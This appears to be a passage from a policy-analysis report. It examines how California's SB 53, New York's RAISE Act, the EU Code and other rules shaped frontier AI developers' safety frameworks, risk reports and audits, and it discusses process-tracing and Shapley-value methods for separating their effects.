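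All of this concerns written commitments, and Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards in February. Anthropic's system cards from April and September 2026 confirm that it now tests models under both policies. Comparing the nuclear and radiological testing reported in its cards before and after the rewrite would help show whether the law preserved any actual work or only the written description of it.

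### Can developers still retreat quietly?

Anthropic claimed in December that SB 53 ensures that developers' existing commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later", as models become more capable or competition intensifies. This claim covers only quiet abandonment. Under the law, Anthropic could still adopt weaker protections against nuclear misuse if it said so and gave a reason.

The end of the pause commitment shows that the pressure Anthropic described was real. Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave the company an incentive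 not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, which could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

SB 53 has no pause requirement, so it could not have preserved Anthropic's pause commitment. The law also did not make Anthropic announce the change, since the company's voluntary policy already committed it to publishing revisions. The pause commitment had also been weaker than many readers thought. Since the policy's second version, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection.

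Anthropic has since moved slightly back toward its earlier position. In April 2026, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. By July, it was saying that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases its formal commitments didn't cover. Those commitments apply mainly when the company has a clear lead over its competitors, or when all of them can show that they have contained the risk. No law required this wording, so a company can partly restore a voluntary policy without a legal requirement.

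The removal of radiological and nuclear risks is a better test of Anthropic's claim, because the company made it quietly and without explanation. If the voluntary policy had been Anthropic's framework under SB 53, the company would have had to justify any material change. Anthropic had named a different document as its legal framework, so on its own reading of the law it did not have to justify the removal. xAI and Google DeepMind had also weakened their frameworks without clear justification in 2025, before the law took effect. These three cases make Anthropic's claim plausible, since they show developers dropping commitments without explanation when no law requires one. To confirm it, researchers would need to see developers explain similar cuts in the frameworks that SB 53 does cover.

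The separation may also have appealed to Anthropic because it limits legal risk. A company that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to put ambitious or changeable promises in a separate document. Anthropic revised its voluntary policy four times between February and July 2026. Some changes made the policy stricter, such as a promise to disclose every redaction in its public risk reports. Another weakened a February promise to show unredacted reports to all staff with regular security clearance, which by July covered only "at least 200" employees. Nothing public shows that Anthropic separated the documents to avoid fines, and wanting to keep the voluntary policy short would be enough to explain the decision.

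### Risk Reports and their several causes

Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each covers all publicly available models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks. Unlike a system card, a Risk Report must also assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Williams and Freund find the information in these reports broadly consistent with what developers must send to California under SB 53 and to the AI Office under the Code.

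That match doesn't establish which rule caused the reports, or whether either did. If SB 53 and the Code would each have been enough to lead Anthropic to write them, removing only one would not have changed the outcome, so the measured effect of each is zero. Yet if neither rule had existed, there might have been no reports.

Anthropic's own earlier work may have been a third sufficient cause of the reports. Anthropic traces them to a document on its safeguards from May 2025. California cannot have prompted that document, because Senator Wiener didn't add internal-use assessments to SB 53 until July. The EU could have, since the Code's third draft, from March, called for a report on each model. A later forerunner, the report on Claude Opus 4.6's risk of sabotage, grew out of Anthropic's voluntary policy. The previous version of that policy required a written case for safety once a model could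 do the work of an entry-level researcher. When Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached this point, it promised sabotage risk reports for future models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It published the Opus 4.6 report on 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 of the policy.

The details of the Risk Reports fit neither law closely:

| Feature | Anthropic's Risk Reports | SB 53's internal-use summaries | Reports under the EU Code |
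|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Every three to six months | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Before each model's release |
| Audience | The public, with redactions | California's Office of Emergency Services | The AI Office |
| Models | All public models and the riskiest internal ones | Models in internal use | Systemic-risk models going on sale in the EU |

Anthropic's decision to publish its Risk Reports looks voluntary, though the laws may well have given it a reason to carry out the analysis. Neither rule requires it to publish a full report of this kind, and Williams and Freund wrote that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. OpenAI and Google are subject to the same laws, so if those laws were enough to make a company publish Risk Reports, they should have done so too.

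### Did Anthropic's policy shape the laws?

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the principles behind voluntary policies, including its own, had helped inform SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Code. The company has an interest in making this claim, because influencing other developers and lawmakers was one of its policy's aims. It made the claim in the post explaining why it was giving up the policy's best-known commitment. Anthropic also wrote there that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months", but Google DeepMind took eight months.

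Outside sources support a weaker version of Anthropic's account. Williams and Freund call company frameworks a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU, although they mention this only as background. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. This is consistent with Anthropic's account, but legislators could also have copied industry practice because companies were less likely to oppose it. The finding also gives Anthropic no more credit than it gives METR or the other developers with frameworks.

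The legislative record contains one specific example of Anthropic's influence. In July 2025, a California committee borrowed a revenue threshold from the company, and legislators later raised it. The threshold came from a separate proposal, not from the Responsible Scaling Policy.

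## New York's RAISE Act and outside audits in 2026

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so researchers could watch developers prepare for it during 2026 rather than reconstruct events afterwards. It was hard to know what to look for, because the final act takes most of its content from California's SB 53, which already covers the same large companies. The San Francisco Public Press found that the borrowed provisions match California's wording by about 95 percent. A developer that complies with SB 53 has therefore already done most of what New York requires, and any separate effect of the RAISE Act must come from the few duties New York added.

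### How the June 2025 bill became a California-style law

The State Senate passed a very different bill on 12 June 2025, according to its sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes (*Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, 2025). The table compares that bill with the final act and SB 53.

| Provision | RAISE, June 2025 | RAISE, March 2026 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the fullest duties | More than $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Same as final RAISE |
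| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | No |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Incidents to report | Events that raise the risk of critical harm, including theft of model weights | Mostly events that have already caused harm | Same as final RAISE |
| Deadline for most reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
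| Public report on each new model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ownership statement | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |

A developer that prepared for the RAISE Act in the summer of 2025 was working from a version that New York replaced before it took effect. Some of that work would still have been useful. The June bill called for a "safety and security protocol", while the final act calls for a framework. A lawyer quoted in the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* saw many conceptual similarities between the two, with more emphasis on risk assessment in the framework.

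Other work done to comply with the June bill would have been unnecessary under the final act. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the June bill's requirement that developers record safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and keep the records for five years after withdrawing the model. Neither the final act nor SB 53 requires this. If a developer began keeping such records in July 2025, the June bill would be a plausible reason, but so would good scientific practice.

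Some companies would also have misjudged whether they were covered. A startup that spent $300 million on computing but earned only $50 million a year would have faced all of the June bill's duties. Under the final act, it is exempt from the framework requirement and has only the lighter duties that apply to every frontier developer.

Legal commentaries differ on whether the June bill required a yearly independent audit. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* and Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* say it did, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that an earlier amendment had already removed the requirement. The official texts support MultiState. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as introduced, mentions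 an "audit report" when it defines what companies may redact. The same definition in the version the Senate passed mentions only the safety protocol.

Senator Wiener agreed to add audits to his bill, SB 53, after a California committee had described the RAISE Act as requiring them. If MultiState is right, New York had already dropped the requirement that California was trying to match.

Governor Hochul signed the June bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature rewrite it. The bill was due to take effect 90 days later, on 19 March, but she didn't sign the amendment until 27 March. On a literal reading, the June text was in force for those eight days. Nothing suggests that any developer treated it as binding or any official tried to enforce it.

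### Who pressed for the rewrite

Industry groups opposed the bill before and after it passed. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported that two groups that had failed to stop the bill in the legislature were urging Hochul to reject it. They were NetChoice, a technology trade association, and the American Innovators Network, which is backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that the network had spent almost $60,000 on Google ads about the bill since late June, and at least $57,000 on Facebook. Alphabet and Meta also concentrated their New York spending on bills of this kind, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

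Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that other AI companies and startups had been urging New York to bring the bill closer to California's SB 53, which the state eventually did. In the second week of December, Hochul sent the legislature a version that replaced the original text with near-verbatim language from the California law. That week, Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, began running advertisements against the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress.

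Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that he had felt "a lot of pressure from the VC community" during the negotiations. He said Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach, and added, "We could not get them to see our point of view on that." The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. A person familiar with the negotiations had given Axios an early account of the governor's draft in which incident reporting was gone.

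It is harder to show that the lobbying changed Hochul's mind. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In her announcement, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, she praised the result as "a unified benchmark" for the leading technology states. A governor could want matching state laws without any pressure from industry. Political donations don't settle the question, because supporters and opponents of the bill both helped raise money for her.

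The lobbying helps explain why there may have been little preparation in 2025. For six months, developers didn't know whether Hochul would sign the bill, veto it or renegotiate it. Companies that were asking her to substitute California's text had little reason to build systems for New York's. They had to prepare for SB 53 by January whatever she decided, and the substitution would let them use that work in New York too.

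### What New York adds to SB 53

The best-known addition is the 72-hour deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, which runs from when a developer determines that one has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe so. An incident identified at noon on a Friday must be reported by noon on Monday, so the company needs people who can classify incidents over a weekend. Under California's 15-day deadline, it could wait until its lawyers were back at work. Both states give developers 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

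A developer that sets up weekend cover in December 2026 might be preparing for Illinois's SB 315 rather than New York's law, since both have the same deadline and take effect at the start of 2027. New York's deadline applies to few events, because the state copied California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face fell outside California's rules and would probably not qualify in New York either. It might well have qualified under the June 2025 bill, which covered events even if they only raised the risk of serious harm.

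METR and Morrison Foerster disagree about whether the framework requirement is stricter than California's. Under the New York State Senate's amended text, a framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each of ten topics, while SB 53 requires it to describe how the developer approaches them. METR reads this as requiring more detail, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two requirements "identical". A framework that says only that the company uses outside experts where appropriate describes an approach, but it hardly explains in detail how the company handles the matter. If several developers replace such statements with names, dates and procedures around January 2027, that would support METR's reading.

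The ownership statement is the most distinctive addition, because neither SB 53 nor the EU Code has anything like it. A large frontier developer must tell the Department of Financial Services who owns and runs the company before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. A privately held company must list everyone who holds a stake of at least 5 percent or held one in the previous five years. Large frontier developers must also pay a share of the oversight office's costs. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so compliance will be easy to see.

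A filing in this form would be close to conclusive evidence that the RAISE Act prompted it. But it would provide almost no information about safety, since a company can name its shareholders without changing how it tests a model.

New York also gave the department power to write rules, which no California agency has under SB 53. The department may consider further requirements to report or publish information, such as what a company learned after an incident. A draft rule would give researchers dated wording to compare with developers' documents, as the drafts of the EU Code did. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that the governor said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". Requiring one would revive the shutdown duty in SB 1047, but would probably need a new law because it goes well beyond reporting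 and publication.

### Signs of preparation by late 2026

On 21 September, Hochul announced the first full-time employee of DIGIT, the state's oversight office, Marc Gilman. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* describes his role as deputy director for the RAISE Act. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later the state attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act. The department has also issued guidance that summaries of internal-use risk assessments are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

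No draft rule and no developer's registration had become public by the end of November. The National Law Review's guide, which covers developments up to 17 November, names no company that had filed. It advises developers to use the remaining weeks to assign staff and rehearse a simulated incident.

The lack of registrations is weak evidence that developers were ignoring the act. The portal had been open for less than three weeks, and a company gains nothing by registering early. Half the websites in the GDPR study left their updates to the last month, and a similar rush would put most New York registrations in December. Some rush is almost certain, because a company that wants to keep operating a frontier model in New York on 1 January must file by then.

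Developers may also have prepared for New York's law in ways that leave no separate evidence. Anthropic designed its compliance framework for other regulations as well as SB 53, so the company could use the same document for New York. Developers could also send New York the quarterly summaries they write for California, with few changes.

The published list will show which companies filed but perhaps not when. If DIGIT added the dates when each company opened an account and submitted its statement, researchers would have one of the few direct measurements of anticipatory compliance with an AI law.

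### Federal moves against state laws

The federal government was trying to stop states from having laws like the RAISE Act while New York prepared to enforce it. President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the act. The order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes two means of pressure: a litigation task force and limits on federal funding for states that enforce certain AI laws.

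In March 2026, the White House went further and urged Congress to override state AI laws, including those that regulate AI development. Davis Wright Tremaine thought the New York and California laws could be "prime targets". But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and Cooley advised companies that both laws remained in force until Congress or the courts acted. By late November, neither Congress nor the courts had blocked either law.

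New York's RAISE Act may be somewhat harder to challenge in court than SB 53. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, while SB 53 has no such limit. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that this limit would help the RAISE Act survive a claim under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that restricts states' interference with interstate trade.

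These moves reduce a developer's expected cost of being unprepared, but how much that matters depends on the duty. Suppose preparing the ownership statement costs $50,000 in lawyers' time. A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year. Counting only that fine, filing is worthwhile if the chance of enforcement is above about one in seven, so filing makes sense even for a company that thinks the federal government will probably win. A team that covers incidents around the clock might cost $2 million a year. The maximum penalty for a first late report is $1 million, so the penalty alone wouldn't justify the team even if enforcement were certain.

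The federal threat should therefore delay expensive preparations more than cheap ones. It could explain a finding of full registration in January but little investment in incident response, though a company that expects no reportable incidents would behave the same way. By opening a portal and announcing an enforcement unit in November, however, New York signalled to companies that it expected the law to survive.

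### The turn to outside auditors and evaluators

The RAISE Act contains no audit requirement, but outside scrutiny became one of the main subjects of AI policy in 2026. Several kinds of scrutiny had similar names. An auditor checks whether a company follows a standard, often the company's own framework. An evaluator tests a model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company and can therefore see models and decisions before a release.

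The table lists the main events that could have led developers to accept more of this scrutiny.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Outside scrutiny involved | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Illinois adopts SB 315 | Independent audits of compliance, from 2028 | Yes |
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose security incidents | None required | No |
| August | EU AI Office sends its first formal requests | Questions about external evaluation | Yes, for models the AI Act covers |
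| 31 August | California's legislature finishes its session | Bills on AI auditing, among other subjects | Only if they became law |
| 10 September | Governor Newsom signs SB 1119 | Independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots | Yes |
| September | Anthropic, then OpenAI, make public pledges | Embedded evaluators | No |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | An external auditor | No |

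Embedded evaluators are a poor match for SB 315, though it is the obvious legal candidate for explaining them. The law takes effect at the start of 2027 and, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes, adds outside audits to duties much like California's. A company could reasonably start looking for an auditor more than a year ahead, since legislators in California had worried that few qualified ones existed. But a compliance audit checks afterward whether a company followed its framework. An auditor can do that from records, without anyone sitting inside the company while it trains a model.

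The security incidents match the September pledges better, because they happened while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing models. A review just before a release could have missed them, while an outsider with continuous access would have had some chance of noticing them. The incidents also happened only weeks before the pledges, but other pressures arrived in the same weeks, including the EU's questions about external evaluation.

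California's bills are a weaker explanation. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* lists AI auditing among the subjects legislators dealt with in late August, so developers knew the idea was still under consideration there. However, the audits in SB 1119 concern children who use companion chatbots. They could lead a chatbot company to hire an auditor without giving it any reason to let outsiders examine its frontier training.

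Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the company's pledge on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: embedded outside evaluators, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Amodei's stated reason was thus the speed of AI development, and Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and promised to match the commitment, so OpenAI's stated reason was largely the same.

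These explanations are informative but not neutral, since a chief executive would rather present a pledge as leadership than as a response to an embarrassing security failure or a coming audit law. Still, Altman's statement suggests how the practice spread. If OpenAI acted because Anthropic had, then whatever led Anthropic to act also indirectly influenced OpenAI, and a comparison of the two companies would miss that effect.

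The White House accord came more than two weeks after the September pledges, so it could have prompted them only if the companies knew it was coming. It is at least as likely that the pledges shaped the accord. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it alongside President Trump. It is voluntary, and no one can enforce it in court.

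If Google, Meta or Nvidia hires an auditor in the months after the accord, the accord is a more plausible direct cause. The cause would be less clear for xAI, which had already promised periodic audits in its December 2025 framework. The accord may also have had a political purpose. Mondaq describes the executives who met Trump in late September as endorsing a federal approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight. If Congress later cited the accord as a reason to override state laws, SB 315's audits might never begin, and companies would have hired auditors partly to avoid a law.

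By late 2026, no completed audit of a frontier developer under SB 315, the accord or the September pledges had become public. SB 315 doesn't require one before 2028. The best example of completed outside work is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which it published on 26 August. The attack clearly prompted the investigation. But METR examined only one incident, and its report doesn't establish whether OpenAI followed its own framework in general.

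New York may provide outside review even though it did not require audits. On 10 November, Hochul opened a research centre at Binghamton University that will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that she had announced the centre in January with $55 million in donations and capital. A developer that expects the centre to read its framework closely has a reason to remove vague or inaccurate passages before January 2027.

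Developers' contracts with outsiders would show much more than their announcements do. An agreement from autumn 2026 that gives evaluators access to unreleased models would fit the September pledges and the summer's incidents. One that starts in late 2027 and covers only compliance with the published framework would point to SB 315. If a company's audit reports go to a board committee, it is probably following the accord. Companies would need to disclose only the signing date, the scope of access and the recipient of the report, not prices or staff names.

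## How far one rule's effect can be separated from another's

Comparing developers, such as xAI and Meta, has so far revealed little about which rule caused which change. Dates have been more useful because they rule out laws whose text nobody could have read when a company made the change. The strongest evidence comes from comparing the wording of one company's successive documents, such as the versions of xAI's framework.

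Political scientists call this kind of work process tracing. Bennett and Checkel, in *Process Tracing*, illustrate it with a row of fifty dominoes found lying on a table. The first domino may have knocked over the rest, or they may have fallen because of wind or a bump to the table. To find out, the observer looks for evidence of the steps in between, such as how the dominoes lie or whether anyone heard them fall in succession. In a company, those steps might be a lawyer's memo about a bill, a redraft of the framework and a decision by the board.

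### Two tests for a cause

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named the main tests. A hoop test looks for evidence that a cause must have left if it operated. In his example, a murder suspect must have been in the state on the day of the murder to be guilty. A suspect who was elsewhere is innocent, but being in the state proves little if many other people were there too.

One hoop test for the effect of SB 53's framework duty is whether a developer published its framework after the duty's text appeared on 8 July 2025. The frameworks published in February 2025 fail this test. xAI's August framework passes, but so does every later framework, so passing doesn't show that the duty caused publication.

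A smoking-gun test is a search for evidence that only one cause would be likely to leave. xAI's footnotes of June 2026 pass this test because xAI credits the Code in them for the framework's terminology. Failing the test doesn't rule out a cause, since the evidence may be hidden. Google DeepMind didn't mention the Code when it announced its threshold for harmful manipulation, but the Code may still have influenced that threshold.

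A few pieces of evidence, such as an ownership statement filed in New York, meet both standards, but a publication date close to a deadline usually meets neither. Collier (2011) warns in *Understanding Process Tracing* against applying these categories rigidly, because the value of a piece of evidence depends on what the researcher already knows.

A match in wording, for example, is stronger evidence of influence if the words were rare beforehand. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the Code influenced Google DeepMind's threshold, and a 90 percent chance that Google would use the term "harmful manipulation" if it did. If developers hardly ever used the term before the Code's drafts, the chance of Google using it without the Code's influence might be 10 percent, and the match should raise the reader's estimate from 50 to 90 percent. If the term was already common and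 that chance was 60 percent, the estimate should rise only to 60 percent. These numbers are invented, but a researcher could get better ones by counting how often the term appears in documents from before November 2024.

That calculation works because the Code either influenced the threshold or didn't. But the Code and Google's own research could both have caused it, so evidence for one isn't automatically evidence against the other. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, observes that explanations very rarely exclude each other, although most guidance on process tracing assumes they do.

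Even a full record of the steps may not show that one led to the next. Minutes might show that a company's lawyers discussed SB 53 in October and that the company revised its framework in December, but it might have made the same revision anyway. *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case* (Wang 2026) offers a partial answer. Different causes can produce the same general kind of outcome, but usually with different details. If a company revised its framework for SB 53, it probably used the statute's definitions, while a company answering critics would have addressed their complaints. Such predictions depend on further assumptions, such as that the lawyers copied the statute's wording instead of paraphrasing it.

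Evidence that one thing caused another is stronger if the details of the second change when the details of the first do. Wang takes this idea from the philosopher David Lewis, who called the pattern "influence". xAI's threshold for a catastrophe is an example. xAI and SB 53 both initially set the threshold at 100 deaths, but this doesn't show that the bill influenced xAI, because xAI chose that figure first. Legislators then lowered the bill's figure and xAI eventually lowered its own, which is hard to explain without SB 53.

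### What can tell overlapping rules apart

Researchers can use four main kinds of evidence to try to separate one rule's effect from another's: provisions that differ between the rules, differences in how exposed developers are to each rule, dated drafts and internal records, and practices that no rule requires. All four are less informative because there are few developers, lawyers give several of them the same advice, and companies apply some policies worldwide.

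Most of the conclusive evidence that a particular law caused a change comes from provisions found only in that law, but such provisions are becoming rarer as states copy one another. According to METR, Illinois, like New York, will require large developers to have a disclosure statement on file from 1 January 2027, with a penalty of $1,000 a day. A filing still shows which law prompted it, because it goes to a particular state's office. But a company that begins compiling the information in December could be preparing for either state's law.

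When a company applies one policy everywhere, it can be hard to tell which law prompted it, even if the laws differ. Incident deadlines are an example. Under the Code, signatories report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights, within five. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. A company that wanted a simple procedure could tell its staff to report everything within two days. That deadline would suggest that the company was responding to the Code, even if it had hired the team because of New York's law. A manual with a different deadline for each authority would reveal more. Lawyers can also make the cause harder to identify by giving every client the same template, so that wording written for one law appears in the framework of a company that the law doesn't cover.

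Comparing developers covered by different laws can help separate the laws' effects, even when the laws contain the same duty. For instance, a developer with $400 million in revenue that sells a large model in Europe faces the AI Act's safety duties but not California's fullest ones. If it changed its practice when the largest American developers did, California's duties for large developers would be a less likely explanation. But developers don't decide independently. If twelve of them took advice from three law firms, and each firm told all its clients to revise their frameworks in the same month, a researcher would have closer to three observations than twelve. Global policies also weaken the comparison, because a company may apply a European requirement to models it sells only outside Europe.

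Dated drafts and internal records are the most direct evidence of why a company acted. They could show which law its lawyers were working from and whether anyone had proposed the change before the law existed. But lawyers' advice is usually confidential, and Bennett and Checkel tell researchers to consider the motives behind each source. A safety team, for example, might cite a law in a memo to get money for something it had wanted for years. If a company writes one framework for all jurisdictions, the comments on a single draft may cite three laws, which would confirm that several rules mattered but not show how much each did. Records from one developer also reveal little about the other eleven, unless the same lawyers advised them.

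Researchers can use practices that no rule requires to estimate general trends. The GDPR study similarly used default encryption, which was spreading for mostly unrelated reasons. Candidates in AI include Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and xAI's test for political bias. Suppose that in one year the share of developers following a typical required practice rises from 40 to 70 percent, while the share following a typical unrequired one rises from 40 to 60 percent. If both would have risen equally without any law, the laws account for 10 of the 30 percentage points.

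That assumption could be wrong in either direction. The laws would look more effective than they were if a company cut unrequired work to pay for compliance, and less effective if the staff it hired for compliance also took on other safety work. Lawyers who recommend the same additional tests to all their clients could also produce a separate trend. With only ten developers, one company's decision moves the result by 10 points, as much as the whole estimated effect.

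### Four changes compared

The table applies these sources to four changes. Its verdicts say whether the evidence supports one rule, several jointly, or no conclusion yet.

| Change | Rules and pledges that call for it | Order of events | Best evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework | Seoul pledge; SB 53; RAISE Act from 2027; Illinois's SB 315 from 2028. The EU Code requires a framework but usually not its publication | Twelve developers published before any law required it | Six new frameworks in February 2025, the month of the Seoul deadline | Several jointly, with the Seoul pledge the main influence on timing |
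| Issuing a separate compliance document | SB 53 requires a framework; no rule requires a separate one | Anthropic published 81 days after SB 53's signature and 13 days before it took effect | Anthropic named SB 53 as a law the document covers | One rule, SB 53, for the timing |
| Reporting incidents to a state | SB 53; RAISE Act and SB 315 from 2027. The Code requires reports to the AI Office | California's duty began in January 2026; no report is public | The agency that receives the report; deadlines in internal manuals | One rule for each state's report; undetermined for the systems that detect incidents |
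| Commissioning outside audits | SB 315 from 2028; White House accord | xAI promised audits in December 2025; SB 315 and the accord followed in 2026 | The date, scope and recipient named in the contract | Undetermined |

The conclusion about frameworks applies only to why developers first published them. Why they continue to do so is a separate question, because SB 53 now requires large developers to publish frameworks, and New York and Illinois will soon require it too.

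The table's firmest conclusion, on separate compliance documents, covers only one company. Anthropic published a legal framework in December 2025 because of SB 53, but the law doesn't explain why the company kept that framework separate from its voluntary policy, since xAI responded to the same law by revising its existing document.

An incident report sent to California's Office of Emergency Services must result from California's law, or from a wish to appear cooperative with it. It is harder to tell which rule caused the monitoring behind the report, because a company needs much the same monitoring to report incidents to California, New York or the European Union, and would want some of it for its own security.

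The conclusion about audits could change quickly, because Illinois's requirements are so specific. As METR describes them, the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings, and the audit report must assess the developer's internal controls and carry the lead auditor's signature. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If a 2026 contract already required sending a copy to the Illinois agency, that would be near-conclusive evidence of SB 315's influence. Without such terms, the accord, the summer's security incidents and the company's own plans would remain possible causes.

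### When either rule would have been enough

Some changes would still have several causes even if every internal record were public. Lawyers call this overdetermination. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) uses the standard example of two people who each carelessly start a fire. The fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Under the usual legal test, a defendant caused the harm only if it would not have happened but for the defendant's act. Neither person meets that test, because the other fire would have burned the house anyway.

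Anthropic's Risk Reports may be a case of this kind. Published frameworks may become another in January 2027, when both SB 53 and the RAISE Act will require them. If either law were removed while the other stayed in force, companies could still have to publish frameworks, so this test could likewise suggest that neither law was the cause.

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a test that avoids this result. An act counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Each fire counts, since each was sufficient. The test also handles causes that are too weak to act alone. Suppose a company will pay for a round-the-clock incident team only if at least two states require fast reporting, and three states do. No single law is sufficient, and the company would keep the team if any one state repealed its law. But each law is a necessary part of a pair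 that would have been enough, so all three count as causes.

Wright's test identifies causes but doesn't measure how much each contributed. Suppose two of ten developers would follow a certain practice without any law. Eight would follow it under rule A alone, six would under rule B alone, and nine do under both. Together the rules added seven developers, but how many of those seven are attributed to each rule depends on which rule the researcher counts first.

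| Way of counting | Rule A | Rule B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| B first, then A | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Average of the two orders | 4.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| Loss if the state repeals only this rule | 3 | 1 | 4 |

If A comes first, it raises the number of developers from two to eight, and B adds one more. If B comes first, it raises the number from two to six, and A adds three. A rule's average contribution over all possible orders is called its Shapley value, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who introduced it in 1953. Here the value is 4.5 developers for A and 2.5 for B.

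The last row shows why the result depends on the order in which the rules are counted. Three developers follow the practice only because of A, and one only because of B. The other three would follow it under either rule. Whichever rule is counted first gets credit for all three, while the Shapley value splits them equally between the two rules.

Splitting the three developers equally is a convention, since no further fact about them would show that 1.5 belong to each rule. Someone could reasonably give two of them to A, perhaps because it carries larger fines, and the credit would then be five and two. In a second article, *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), Ferey and Dehez connect a weighted version of the method with American tort law, which divides damages first by causation and then by responsibility. Those weights come from a judgment about responsibility,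 and a researcher comparing laws would have to make a similar one.

The AI laws have no single chronology, which makes it hard to separate their effects by counting them in chronological order. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act three months before California's passed SB 53, but New York's law takes effect a year after California's. The Code's first draft came out before either bill had a public text. If developers act in anticipation, the effective dates aren't obviously the right ones to use.

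The calculation also needs numbers that nobody has. Ferey and Dehez stress that only the result with every cause present is observed, while the results for all smaller combinations are hypothetical. The EU Code, SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 can combine in 15 ways, and once all four are in force, researchers will observe only one of them. A Shapley value for SB 53 would therefore be an average of estimates, most of them for combinations of rules that never occurred.

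Many decisions don't require dividing the credit between rules. A state considering repeal of rule A should expect to lose three developers, not 4.5. If Congress overrode both rules, the loss would be seven, more than the sum of the two separate losses. Estimates of the effect of repealing each state law separately would therefore badly understate what a federal override would undo, unless the EU's rules kept the practice in place.

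### A study of the RAISE Act that could still be done

The RAISE Act gives researchers a chance to record practices and make predictions before a law takes effect. They would start with a fixed list of practices, perhaps 40, and note which rules and pledges require each one. The list should include some practices that no rule or pledge requires.

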